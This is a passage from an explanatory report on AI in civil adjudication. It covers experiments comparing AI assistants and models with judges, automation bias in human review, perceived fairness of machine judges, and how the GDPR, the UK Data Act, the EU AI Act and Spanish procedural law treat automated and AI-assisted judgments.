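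Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time per requirement. When a creditor had asked for more than its original claim allowed, they caught the problem 94% of the time, against 61% for students working alone. For defects that should have led to outright refusal, the figures were 82% and 73%, but each group had only 11 such reviews, so the difference is a single case. The assistant also reduced the share of defect-free files in which students wrongly found such a defect, from 18% to 9%.

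Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On some points, however, they accepted a wrong recommendation where students working alone had reached the right answer. This is automation bias in a civil file, but it affected few cases, and the benefit of the assistant's correct advice outweighed it.

Students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although the difference was not statistically significant. For example, the assistant got the debtor's address wrong 11% of the time, while students using it got it wrong 8% of the time. The students did worse on the remaining requirement, whether the request matched the original claim, with an error rate of 9% against the assistant's 7%. If they caught half of the assistant's mistakes there, they must also have changed about 6% of its correct answers to wrong ones, well above the 1%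 in the illustrative model.

The design of the tool probably helped. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them less likely to accept it. The gains were clearest for facts deep in long documents, such as the date of the last payment, where checking a quotation is quicker than finding it. They also mention an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time needed to read legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone did not improve the students' speed or the quality of their work.

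Errors would be harder to catch in a contested case. The debt assistant has to answer every requirement on a fixed list, and the reviewer can check the passage behind each answer. A draft judgment has no such list, so if the software overlooks an issue, the judge sees no "not satisfied" entry to flag it. The students also had a checklist and more than twice the time that court staff have, and they worked for only one session, which gave them less opportunity to become careless.

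### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

A much larger experiment involved serving judges and their real civil and criminal cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and six lectures on how to use it. JudgeGPT is an assistant that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. Another 180 judges received the tool and a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 took only the general course.

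Training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who had the lectures sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the tool and the general course. Districts with more trained judges also closed more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was about 1,848 cases per year, or 6.3%. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases did not rise.

Mehmood and colleagues also used a language model to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later judgment higher about 59% of the time in the group with the lectures and 42% in the group without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers assessed a sample of the pairs, and their combined assessment matched the model's in 70.6% of cases, nearly as often as the two lawyers agreed with each other.

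The results suggest that a sudden collapse in the quality of judging is unlikely. They do not show how many of the tool's mistakes the judges caught, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong. Losing parties appealed about as often as before, and higher courts may need several years to decide whether those appeals were justified. The comparison of judgments covered clarity, the presentation of facts and legal reasoning, but a judgment can do well on all three and still rely on a fact that the case file contradicts.

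In nearly 60% of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked for something close to the decision itself, such as an assessment of the right outcome or an order written with little input. The lectures led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where language models are more likely to invent an answer.

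### Forming a view before reading the draft

Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they have thought about the case first. In two psychology experiments, participants judged defendants with help from a simulated AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they saw it before, rather than after, making their own judgment. The participants were not deciding real cases, but the result fits the concern about AI drafts, which a judge normally reads before writing anything.

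In *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, Schlegel similarly warns fellow judges that AI may shape their analysis instead of supporting it if they turn to it before reading the record and hearing the arguments. He suggests starting with questions they already know the answer to. By contrast, the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?* reports that the American Arbitration Association's technology chief said the idea behind the association's AI Arbitrator is to "let the AI lead".

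Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, ran an informal test in which he wrote a 130-page ruling in the usual way, noted how long it took, and had an AI tool produce a draft only after he had released the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*. Writing the full ruling first is a good way to learn where a tool goes wrong, but it doesn't save time. Reaching a short provisional view first, with a figure and the main reason, might preserve some of the independent check while still saving some time.

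### Whether judges make good overseers

Banks considers overseeing a court's AI too big a task for judges alone, even though their legal training, authority over the result and duty to think for themselves may make them seem the natural choice. The article assesses their suitability against the EU's AI Act, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It examines the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring when they decide whether to override, disregard or defer to an output.

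A judge gets little feedback on her reviewing. She does not know which mistakes she missed unless somebody appeals, and she may never learn that a draft she changed was right. Most judges also have little practice. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that, of 112 American federal judges who answered a survey in late 2025, more than 60% had used generative AI for their work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. Only 22% of the judges in the sample responded, so these figures are uncertain.

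*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) argues that judges may lack full control over the systems they use, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies to share the responsibility. Such a body could put drafts with known mistakes into training exercises and count how many the judges find, which no single judge could do alone. Some scholars would also require public institutions to publish evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a tool for important decisions. A court would then have to estimate *d* before relying on it.

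The Los Angeles project may provide some of this evidence. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court, long enough to see whether staff come to trust the assistant too much or too little after using it on hundreds of real files.

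## How AI decisions compare with judges' in accuracy and perceived fairness

If a court let software decide cases alone, no one would be there to catch its mistakes, so the software would need to be at least as accurate as the judge it replaced. Losing parties would also need to accept its decisions. Researchers have mostly studied accuracy and acceptance separately, using invented cases.

### Giving language models the judges' cases

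Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice given language models a case that other researchers had already tested on real judges. *Judge AI* (2025) describes the first, an invented appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of the model, GPT-4o, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment resembled the model. The study is mainly of historical interest because GPT-4o is long out of date and civil courts don't hear war crimes appeals.

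The second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used an ordinary civil claim about a woman who was badly injured in a car her friend was driving. An earlier judge had established the facts and valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. The remaining question was which state's law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so applying Kansas law would reduce her award by $500,000.

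Klerman and Spamann (2024) had written this case for 61 federal judges, in eight versions that combined three variables:

- **The court.** A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time.
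- **The accident.** It happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and both people always lived in the other state.
- **The parties.** Either the injured woman or the driver was the more sympathetic character, for example a paramedic rather than a drug dealer.

Each judge received one version, with the earlier judge's findings, both sides' written arguments and the full text of every source they cited, and had 50 minutes to decide. Posner and Saran gave the same documents to GPT-5, OpenAI's latest model at the time, and ran it 25 times on each version.

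| Court | Judges who gave the expected answer | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. Posner and Saran also read the model's short written reasons and found them clear and accurate.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, who normally have more time and can consult law clerks and colleagues. Only 13 judges received the Wyoming version, so the 77% is a rough figure. The 200 runs all came from one model, so they are weak evidence of how other models would do.

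Many of the judges' departures from the expected answer were plain mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who did not give that answer, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. They had counted the driver's move after the accident, although the legal test is where people lived when the accident happened. Posner and Saran suggest that other judges may have wanted to avoid the cap because it seemed unjust to a seriously injured woman. Kansas law was the expected answer for 46% of the judges, but only 31% chose it. The sample is too small to establish this motive, but two Wyoming judges cited a public policy exception to avoid the cap.

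### Other models, other wording

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with seven more models. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, GPT-4o 90%, o4-mini 79% and Llama 4 Maverick 75%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 each scored 50%, slightly below the judges.

GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. This is the kind of consistency that supporters of automation want, but a Wyoming court that used GPT-4.1 would have decided every such case wrongly. Judges who make different mistakes at least harm different people, and their disagreement can alert an appeal court to a problem.

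Earlier models often gave different answers to the same question. *Silicon Formalism* cites a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win hypothetical disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Other researchers found that small changes in wording could change a model's answer to a legal question.

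GPT-5 did much better on the accident case. Its answer correctly changed when the place of the accident changed, and stayed the same when only the parties' characters changed. It still gave the expected answer every time when Posner and Saran reworded the instructions to tell it that it was in an experiment and that the sympathetic details were deliberate. But the test covered only one dispute, one legal question and two sets of instructions. A court could run a similar test on the kinds of claims it often hears, changing a legally relevant date in some copies of a case and an irrelevant name in others.

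Some changes in the wording of a model's instructions have a large effect because they change the task. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, researchers compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice, while the people balanced the two. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote its instructions would decide in advance, for every case, how to weigh law against justice, which judges now decide case by case.

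### When nobody knows the right answer

Posner and Saran doubt the scoring of their own experiment. Under the South Dakota standard, a court considers several connections, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. The legal sources in the file allow some exceptions to the law of the shared home state. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the medical treatment and the car rental were all there. Posner and Saran are not sure that such a decision is wrong, and if it isn't, the true gap between judges and GPT-5 is smaller than the one in the table. This argument doesn't apply to the 14 judges who used the wrong date to determine where the driver lived.

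A perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5 applied the law correctly in Wyoming, but in South Dakota, where the standard leaves room for disagreement, it shows that GPT-5 agreed with the researchers about how to apply that standard.

Judges' own decisions are also a flawed benchmark, because a system that matches them can repeat their errors. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) tested models on criminal sentencing, where the correct sentence is unknown, and used the judges' average as a substitute. Every model was closer to that average than the judges themselves were. The study treats this as a sign of greater accuracy, but the measure rewards any system that stays near the average. Suppose that judges award between €4,000 and €8,000 for the same scar, with an average of €6,000. A program that looked up the average would score perfectly, even if judges generally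 undervalue scars.

Some legal standards refer to ordinary people, so researchers can also test AI against ordinary people's judgments. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether AI can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. Critics often accuse judges of relying on elite intuitions to decide this, and only wealthy litigants can afford surveys. A good prediction could help check a judge's intuition. It would not settle a case in which the law sets a higher standard than the average person would, such as one about the care expected of a surgeon.

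### Whether people find a machine judge fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports the best-known experiments on perceived fairness. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans each read a short story about a man who lost his case. In the civil version, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera that he said had a smudge on the lens. The other versions concerned bail and a prison sentence.

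The stories also varied in whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy or impossible to follow. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. When the reasoning was easy to follow, anyone could use a flowchart to see how a different fact would have changed the result. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

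| Change to the story | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Intelligible decision instead of an unintelligible one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the second experiment, the benefits of a hearing and an intelligible decision add up to 0.582, almost exactly the size of the fairness gap between humans and algorithms. So participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. But these features raised humans' ratings at least as much, so the gap remained when humans and algorithms followed the same procedure.

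Software can therefore make up for its disadvantage in perceived fairness only where humans now offer little procedure, which could include small claims that court staff or judges decide on paper with little explanation. A party to a contested trial already gets a hearing and a reasoned judgment, so replacing the judge with software would probably make the trial seem less fair.

In the camera case, the average rating was 3.59 for the human and 3.24 for the algorithm, both below the middle of the scale. Ratings for the bail and sentencing stories averaged more than a point higher, so the kind of case mattered more than who decided it. Participants may have disliked the seller's terms, which forced John into arbitration, but the experiment did not test this.

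Chen and colleagues also estimated that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap in the bail story, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. The sense that the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12.0%, and his opportunity to speak for only 2.0%. If these estimates are right, people might accept machine judges once they see good evidence of accuracy. However, the estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions, and much of the gap remained unexplained.

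The participants were observers reading about a stranger, so a person who has just lost €600 may react differently. They also took part before ChatGPT existed, and few had probably talked to a computer that could answer sensibly. The flowchart is also a problem, because it describes rule-based software much better than it describes a language model. A language model can write reasons that are easy to read, but a party could not reliably use them to work out what the model would have decided on other facts.

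Later research, including the 2026 study of 7,651 people described in the previous section, has found the same gap. Attitudes to AI assistance can be more favourable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*, a nationally representative sample of Kenyans considered an AI law clerk's influence on a case no less legitimate than a human clerk's. But a clerk only advises, so the survey does not show that Kenyans would accept an AI judge.

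### Unanswered, rule-bound and discretionary claims

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence about unanswered claims, which produce most civil judgments. Posner and Saran's models always had arguments from both sides, and John Smith always contested his case. A court that wants to automate default judgments would learn more from the Los Angeles project described in the previous section. The fairness results suggest that a debtor might not mind software replacing a clerk who offers no hearing, but these studies did not test this with debtors.

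The evidence for AI's accuracy is strongest for claims that depend on a clear rule and established facts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes under the Wyoming rule, while three of 13 judges made at least one. Given the rule that a customer who asks for a repair may deduct the cost, and the fact that the gearbox customer asked, such a model would very probably award the garage €1,300. But in a real case, the model would have to establish that fact itself by finding the request among forty messages, and the accident experiment did not test that ability.

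For discretionary claims, the newest models tested stay close to the most obvious reading of the law, but the results do not show that this produces better decisions. The American bankruptcy judge Norton (2025) quotes Posner and Saran's conclusion from the first experiment that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when it would lead to a bad outcome. Posner and Saran added that GPT-4o decided like the students, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. Professionals may be better at most of the job and still read precedents less carefully than students do, which weakens this argument.

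A judge who departs from a rule to help one party in a civil case also harms the other, which is easy to overlook. The judges who avoided the Kansas cap may have wanted justice for the injured woman, but her friend would have had to pay about half of the $750,000 himself. He could fairly say that the law protected him and that a judge's sense of justice took that protection away.

### Judging by the output alone

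Eugene Volokh thinks courts should accept an AI judge if its written decisions are good enough, however it produces them. *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes testing the quality of a program's decisions in a competition. The program and, for example, ten average judges would each decide the same ten cases, and a panel of experts would assess the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would only have to match the average judge, because that is who it would replace. In ABA Journal's *Judged by an Algorithm*, Volokh predicts that many people would switch to the cheaper AI judges if the programs did at least as well as human judges in such competitions.

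The panel would assess persuasiveness. Volokh argues that judges, like lawyers, write to persuade their readers, who may be the parties, other judges or an appeal court. A program that could write winning arguments for lawyers could therefore write one for each possible result and choose the most persuasive. Courts could first use it to draft opinions, then let it decide cases if judges consistently adopted its drafts. That last step is doubtful, because judges may also adopt drafts they have not checked properly.

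Persuasiveness is also a poor test of whether an opinion gets the facts right, and Volokh accepts that fact-finding needs a different test. An opinion awarding the garage €1,900 could persuade every expert on the panel if none of them had read the customer's messages.

A deeper objection is that reasons are part of a judicial decision, so a court cannot assess the result without asking how it was reached. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that this would be a problem even for a system that accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, because its output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and not from the kind of rationale that a valid decision needs. Long before language models existed, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that court decisions are distinctive because the parties take part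 in them by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. On that view, a system that cannot respond to reasons is not judging, even if its results are correct.

Volokh's proposal to require AI judges to write opinions partly meets this objection. If a program really compared the arguments for each side before choosing a result, those arguments would help determine the outcome. But it is hard to know whether a given program works that way, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Posner gave the same warning in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

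Judges' written opinions may also omit the real reason for a decision. In one group of the South Dakota cases, 17 judges chose the law without a cap when the expected answer was to apply the cap, and none of them mentioned the cap in their reasons. GPT-4o made the same choice in 21 decisions and mentioned the cap in seven of them. If some of the judges were trying to avoid the cap, they left the real reason out of their opinions, and GPT-4o's opinions were more open about it.

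Volokh's approach is therefore most convincing where someone can check the result independently, as with a date or a sum of money. In a close case, an expert panel might find opinions for either side equally persuasive, so the competition would give no reason to prefer either result. Posner wants a person to decide those cases, "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

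## When the law counts a human as involved and when it requires one

Data protection law gives people extra rights when nobody took a real part in a decision about them. Other laws reserve judgments to judges, even if software would decide cases more accurately. A judge who signs an AI draft without checking it may comply with these other laws, at least on paper, and still not count as involved under data protection law.

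### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers courts as well as companies. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to pay €1,900 has legal effects. Only human beings have this right, so it would protect the gearbox customer but not the garage, if the garage is a company.

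The three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Defendants have no contract with the court and usually have not consented, so a court would normally need a law authorising the automated decision. Germany's automatic payment orders appear to meet this condition, since the code of civil procedure permits machine processing and lets debtors object.

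It is debatable whether Article 22 covers those orders. Recital 71, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the GDPR, describes decisions "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, such as their reliability or economic situation. A program that checks whether a form is complete arguably evaluates nothing personal. But Article 22 doesn't say that a decision must evaluate personal aspects, and it mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing.

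*CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that the word "solely" has worried lawyers for years, because an organisation might escape Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines, revised in 2018, that reject token human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count as human involvement.

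Judges easily meet the conditions of authority and competence, but the condition about data is harder to meet. The judge who reads only the software's draft in the gearbox case has not considered the customer's forty messages, so under these guidelines her judgment could count as solely automated even though she signed it. The European Data Protection Supervisor has since published a checklist for assessing whether human intervention can work in practice, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The checklist is written for the EU's own institutions, but a national court could use it too.

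When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22 gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, without listing them. The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) has since held that these measures must include the same three rights. Without that ruling, legislators could have authorised automated judgments with rather weak safeguards.

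### Who enforces Article 22 against a court

The GDPR binds courts, but Article 55 bars data protection authorities from supervising them when they act judicially, in order to protect judicial independence. In a 2022 Dutch case, the CJEU interpreted this exclusion broadly and applied it even to a court that had let a journalist see documents from a case file. Producing a judgment is at least as judicial an act, so the exclusion must cover it too.

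So a customer who believes that software really decided his case cannot expect the data protection authority to investigate the judge. He would have to raise the point on appeal, sue the court as the body responsible for the data, or complain to whatever body the judiciary has set up for such matters. Article 23 also lets national legislators restrict Article 22 rights where necessary and proportionate to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

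Each of these routes depends on the customer knowing how the judge worked. A judgment does not normally record whether the judge opened the evidence, and an appeal court would be reluctant to question her about it. Article 22 is therefore easier to apply to a system that openly issues judgments without a judge than to one in which a judge approves drafts too quickly.

### When a score is already the decision

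A loan dispute raised the question of how the law treats a decision that a human formally makes but that mostly follows a machine. A German lender refused a woman credit after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates a score that predicts whether someone will repay, by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. When the woman asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and roughly explained how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the decisions.

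In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. As for its effects, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

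The score was itself an automated decision because the bank drew "strongly" on it. A narrower reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency would not have had to explain a preparatory step, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how the agency had produced it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

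### Applying the SCHUFA ruling to a judge's draft

Suppose judges at one court approve 980 of every 1,000 AI drafts without changing the result. The software writes each draft without any human decision, and the draft nearly always determines what the party has to pay. On this reasoning, the draft is the decision and the judge is in the same position as the bank. Her signature would not change that, so the court would need a law that authorises the drafts and provides a right to human intervention.

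There are good arguments against extending the ruling this far. It concerned three parties, one of which held information that the other two lacked, whereas a court has the whole file and may run its own software. Unlike a bank, a judge also has a legal duty to hear both sides and reach her own decision. SCHUFA's score profiled a person, while a draft about a gearbox is mainly about a contract and a repair.

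The ruling would fit some civil decisions more closely. A judge deciding whether a debtor may pay in instalments might receive a computer's estimate of how likely the debtor is to keep up the payments. That is almost the same calculation as SCHUFA's. If judges refused instalments nearly every time the estimate was low, the estimate would itself probably count as an automated decision.

The rate at which judges approve full drafts is a poor guide to whether they draw strongly on the software, because it counts judges who review a draft carefully and agree with it together with those who read nothing. The CJEU did not need to make this distinction for the banks, because nobody suggested that they calculated their own scores first. A court that wanted to show it was outside Article 22 could have its judges record a provisional result before they open the draft.

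If the ruling did apply, the party would also gain a right to meaningful information about the logic behind the draft. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another dispute about a credit score, the CJEU held that such information must explain the procedure and principles actually used, in a form the person can understand. A language model's explanation of its draft might not meet that standard, because it may not describe how the model actually produced the draft.

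### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under these, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Token involvement therefore does not count, which was already the data protection authorities' position, but the new articles do not include the authorities' list of what a reviewer has to do.

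The larger change is that automated decisions now need one of the old exceptions only if they use sensitive information, such as data about health, religion or ethnic origin. An organisation may make other automated decisions if it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

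This distinction would divide civil claims by the data they involve rather than by how hard they are to decide, which is slightly odd. The stricter rule would not apply to a £300 parking claim, which involves no sensitive data, and it might not apply to a contested building dispute worth £2 million. A claim for a broken wrist involves medical records, so to automate that judgment without explicit consent, a court would need a law that required or authorised it and a substantial public interest in using the data. The rule keeps many injury claims away from full automation, which seems sensible, but it does so because they contain medical facts.

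The Act only removes an obstacle in data protection law. It does not give courts the power to issue automated judgments, and the civil procedure rules would still have to allow a program to act as "the court".

Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful human involvement. A minister could require a reviewer to see the original evidence, or could accept a brief check of a summary. This is convenient for lenders and employers who want certainty, but it is more sensitive for courts because the government is often a party to civil cases and would be defining how much attention a judge must give those cases. UK courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it.

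### Court software under the AI Act

A meaningful human role takes a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take a system out of the "high-risk" category under the EU's AI Act. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in its account of the European Commission's draft guidelines, explains that the system stays in that category because it still has the same purpose. A court therefore cannot avoid the strict rules for high-risk systems by promising that a judge will check everything.

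Annex III to the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, prepare for an assessment or improve work that a human has already finished. The European Commission has published examples for courts:

- Software that drafts all or part of a judgment is high-risk.
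- Software that generates decisions on small claims, or payment orders, from case data and templates is also high-risk, and no exemption applies.
- A tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests which precedents apply is high-risk, but an ordinary keyword search is not.
- Transcribing a hearing, removing names from judgments and building a chronology from the evidence are outside the category.
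- A program that sorts new claims by type is exempt. It loses the exemption if it recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks, even if staff review the recommendation.
- A program that compares a judge's own finished draft with the file and points out facts the draft has not addressed is exempt, provided that it does not suggest how to resolve them.

These examples suggest that the two German tools for mass claims would be classified differently. OLGA extracts facts and groups similar cases in diesel appeals, which could qualify as a preparatory task. Frauke also assembles passages for the judgment, and the Commission would assess such a combination as a whole. Frauke is therefore probably high-risk if it counts as an AI system.

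The Commission is less convincing on chronologies. It says they organise the file without analysing it, but somebody or something has to choose which events to include. A timeline of the gearbox dispute that left out the customer's request for a repair could cost him €600, just as a summary that omitted it could. The exemption for programs that check a judge's draft is easier to defend. Such a program might well point out the message she had overlooked, after she had formed her own view.

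None of this guidance is final. The Commission presented its draft in May 2026, took comments until 23 June and has no formal timetable for adopting it, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

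### What Article 14 requires and from when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the abilities an overseer should have. She should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, ignore or override that output, and stop the system. She should also remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the court, as the user, has to choose suitable overseers and support them.

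Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias between the developer and the organisation using the system. The developer must enable the people overseeing the system to be aware of the bias. But awareness does not necessarily prevent it, and the Act sets no minimum share of errors that a judge must catch. A drafting tool could meet Article 14 with a clear warning, good training material and a button that rejects the draft, even if judges almost never pressed it.

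Courts do not yet have to comply with these duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them. The rules for Annex III systems, including those for courts, will now apply from 2 December 2027, as explained in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the burden on developers is partly due to delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision.

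A system already on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030, according to the compliance software company Modulos. If courts count as public authorities for this purpose, a drafting tool that a court installed in 2026 and left largely unchanged could run for nearly four years before Article 14 applied to it.

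The amendments also strengthen the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems for the administration of justice from the Office's exclusive powers. National authorities will therefore supervise the developers of those systems, but they may not interfere with courts acting judicially. As with the GDPR, the rules will probably be easier to enforce against the software's seller than against a judge who uses it carelessly.

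### Whether the AI Act forbids an automated judgment

Recital 61 of the Act is clear that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Deputat relies on such a prohibition when she calls fully automated judging purely theoretical in the EU.

The Act's binding articles do not prohibit automated judgments. Article 5 lists the banned practices and does not include them. The 2026 amendments added bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, neither of which concerns courts. Under the CJEU's settled case law, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot create a duty that no article contains. Article 14 does not prohibit automated judgments either, because a human on the loop can be enough for the effective oversight it requires.

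Point 8(a) probably covers software that replaces the judge, although it refers to software that *assists* a judicial authority. Read very literally, it would arguably exclude such a program because there is no judge left to assist, and the most powerful systems would then have the fewest rules. But the judicial authority can be the court as an institution, which the program still serves. The Commission's example also refers to software that generates "(draft) decisions" in small claims, and the brackets suggest that the Commission had both drafts and finished decisions in mind.

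The Act is better read as treating an automated judgment as high-risk without banning it, and as assuming that other law, such as a national constitution, a procedural code or the right to a fair trial, will require a judge. A government that wanted to automate a class of judgments would face a strong political statement in recital 61, but the legal obstacles would come from that other law.

The Act has little effect on the automatic judgments that already exist. Recital 12 excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so Germany's payment-order program is probably not an AI system under the Act. If a court replaced it with a learned model, the model would be high-risk.

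### Spain's three kinds of court act

Spain has tried to make this distinction in its procedural law. Royal Decree-Law 6/2023, which the government adopted in December 2023 as part of a plan to modernise the courts, distinguishes automated, proactive and assisted acts (BOE, *Real Decreto-ley 6/2023, de 19 de diciembre*, consolidated text, 2023).

An **automated act** is one that a suitably programmed information system produces without human intervention in the individual case. Article 56 allows automated acts for procedural steps and simple decisions that require no legal interpretation. Its examples are numbering the pages of a file, archiving a case, producing copies and certificates, generating registers, checking that someone has authority to represent a party, and declaring that a judgment is final. The list is not exhaustive, but none of these examples is similar to an order to pay.

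A **proactive act** is an automated act that the system starts by itself, using information from one file to produce a notice or a direct effect in that file or another. For example, the record of a debtor's bankruptcy might trigger a warning in every other court where somebody is suing that debtor.

In an **assisted act**, the system generates a full or partial draft of a complex document, possibly with algorithms, to support a decision. Under Article 57, the draft is never a decision by itself. The system may generate a draft only when the user wants it, and the user must be free to change all of it. A judge, a prosecutor or a *letrado*, the legally trained official who runs much of the procedure, must then validate the final text under their own responsibility. Letrados make some procedural decisions themselves, so the human in the loop is not always a judge.

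Under the decree's rule on who may trigger a draft, a Spanish court cannot have its system place a finished draft in every file before the judge opens it. The judge can read the evidence and form a view first, which seems to help people catch a machine's errors. But the decree does not require her to do so, and a judge with a heavy workload may request the draft immediately. The "user" who may trigger a draft could also be a member of her staff.

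For automated acts, the system must make it possible to identify, trace and justify each act, to perform the same act without automation, and to disable or reverse acts it has already produced. Article 57 does not require assisted drafts to be identifiable, so a party may never learn that a judgment began as one. Article 58 requires the decision criteria for all three kinds of act to be public and objective, and it allows a technical committee to audit the systems, including their source code.

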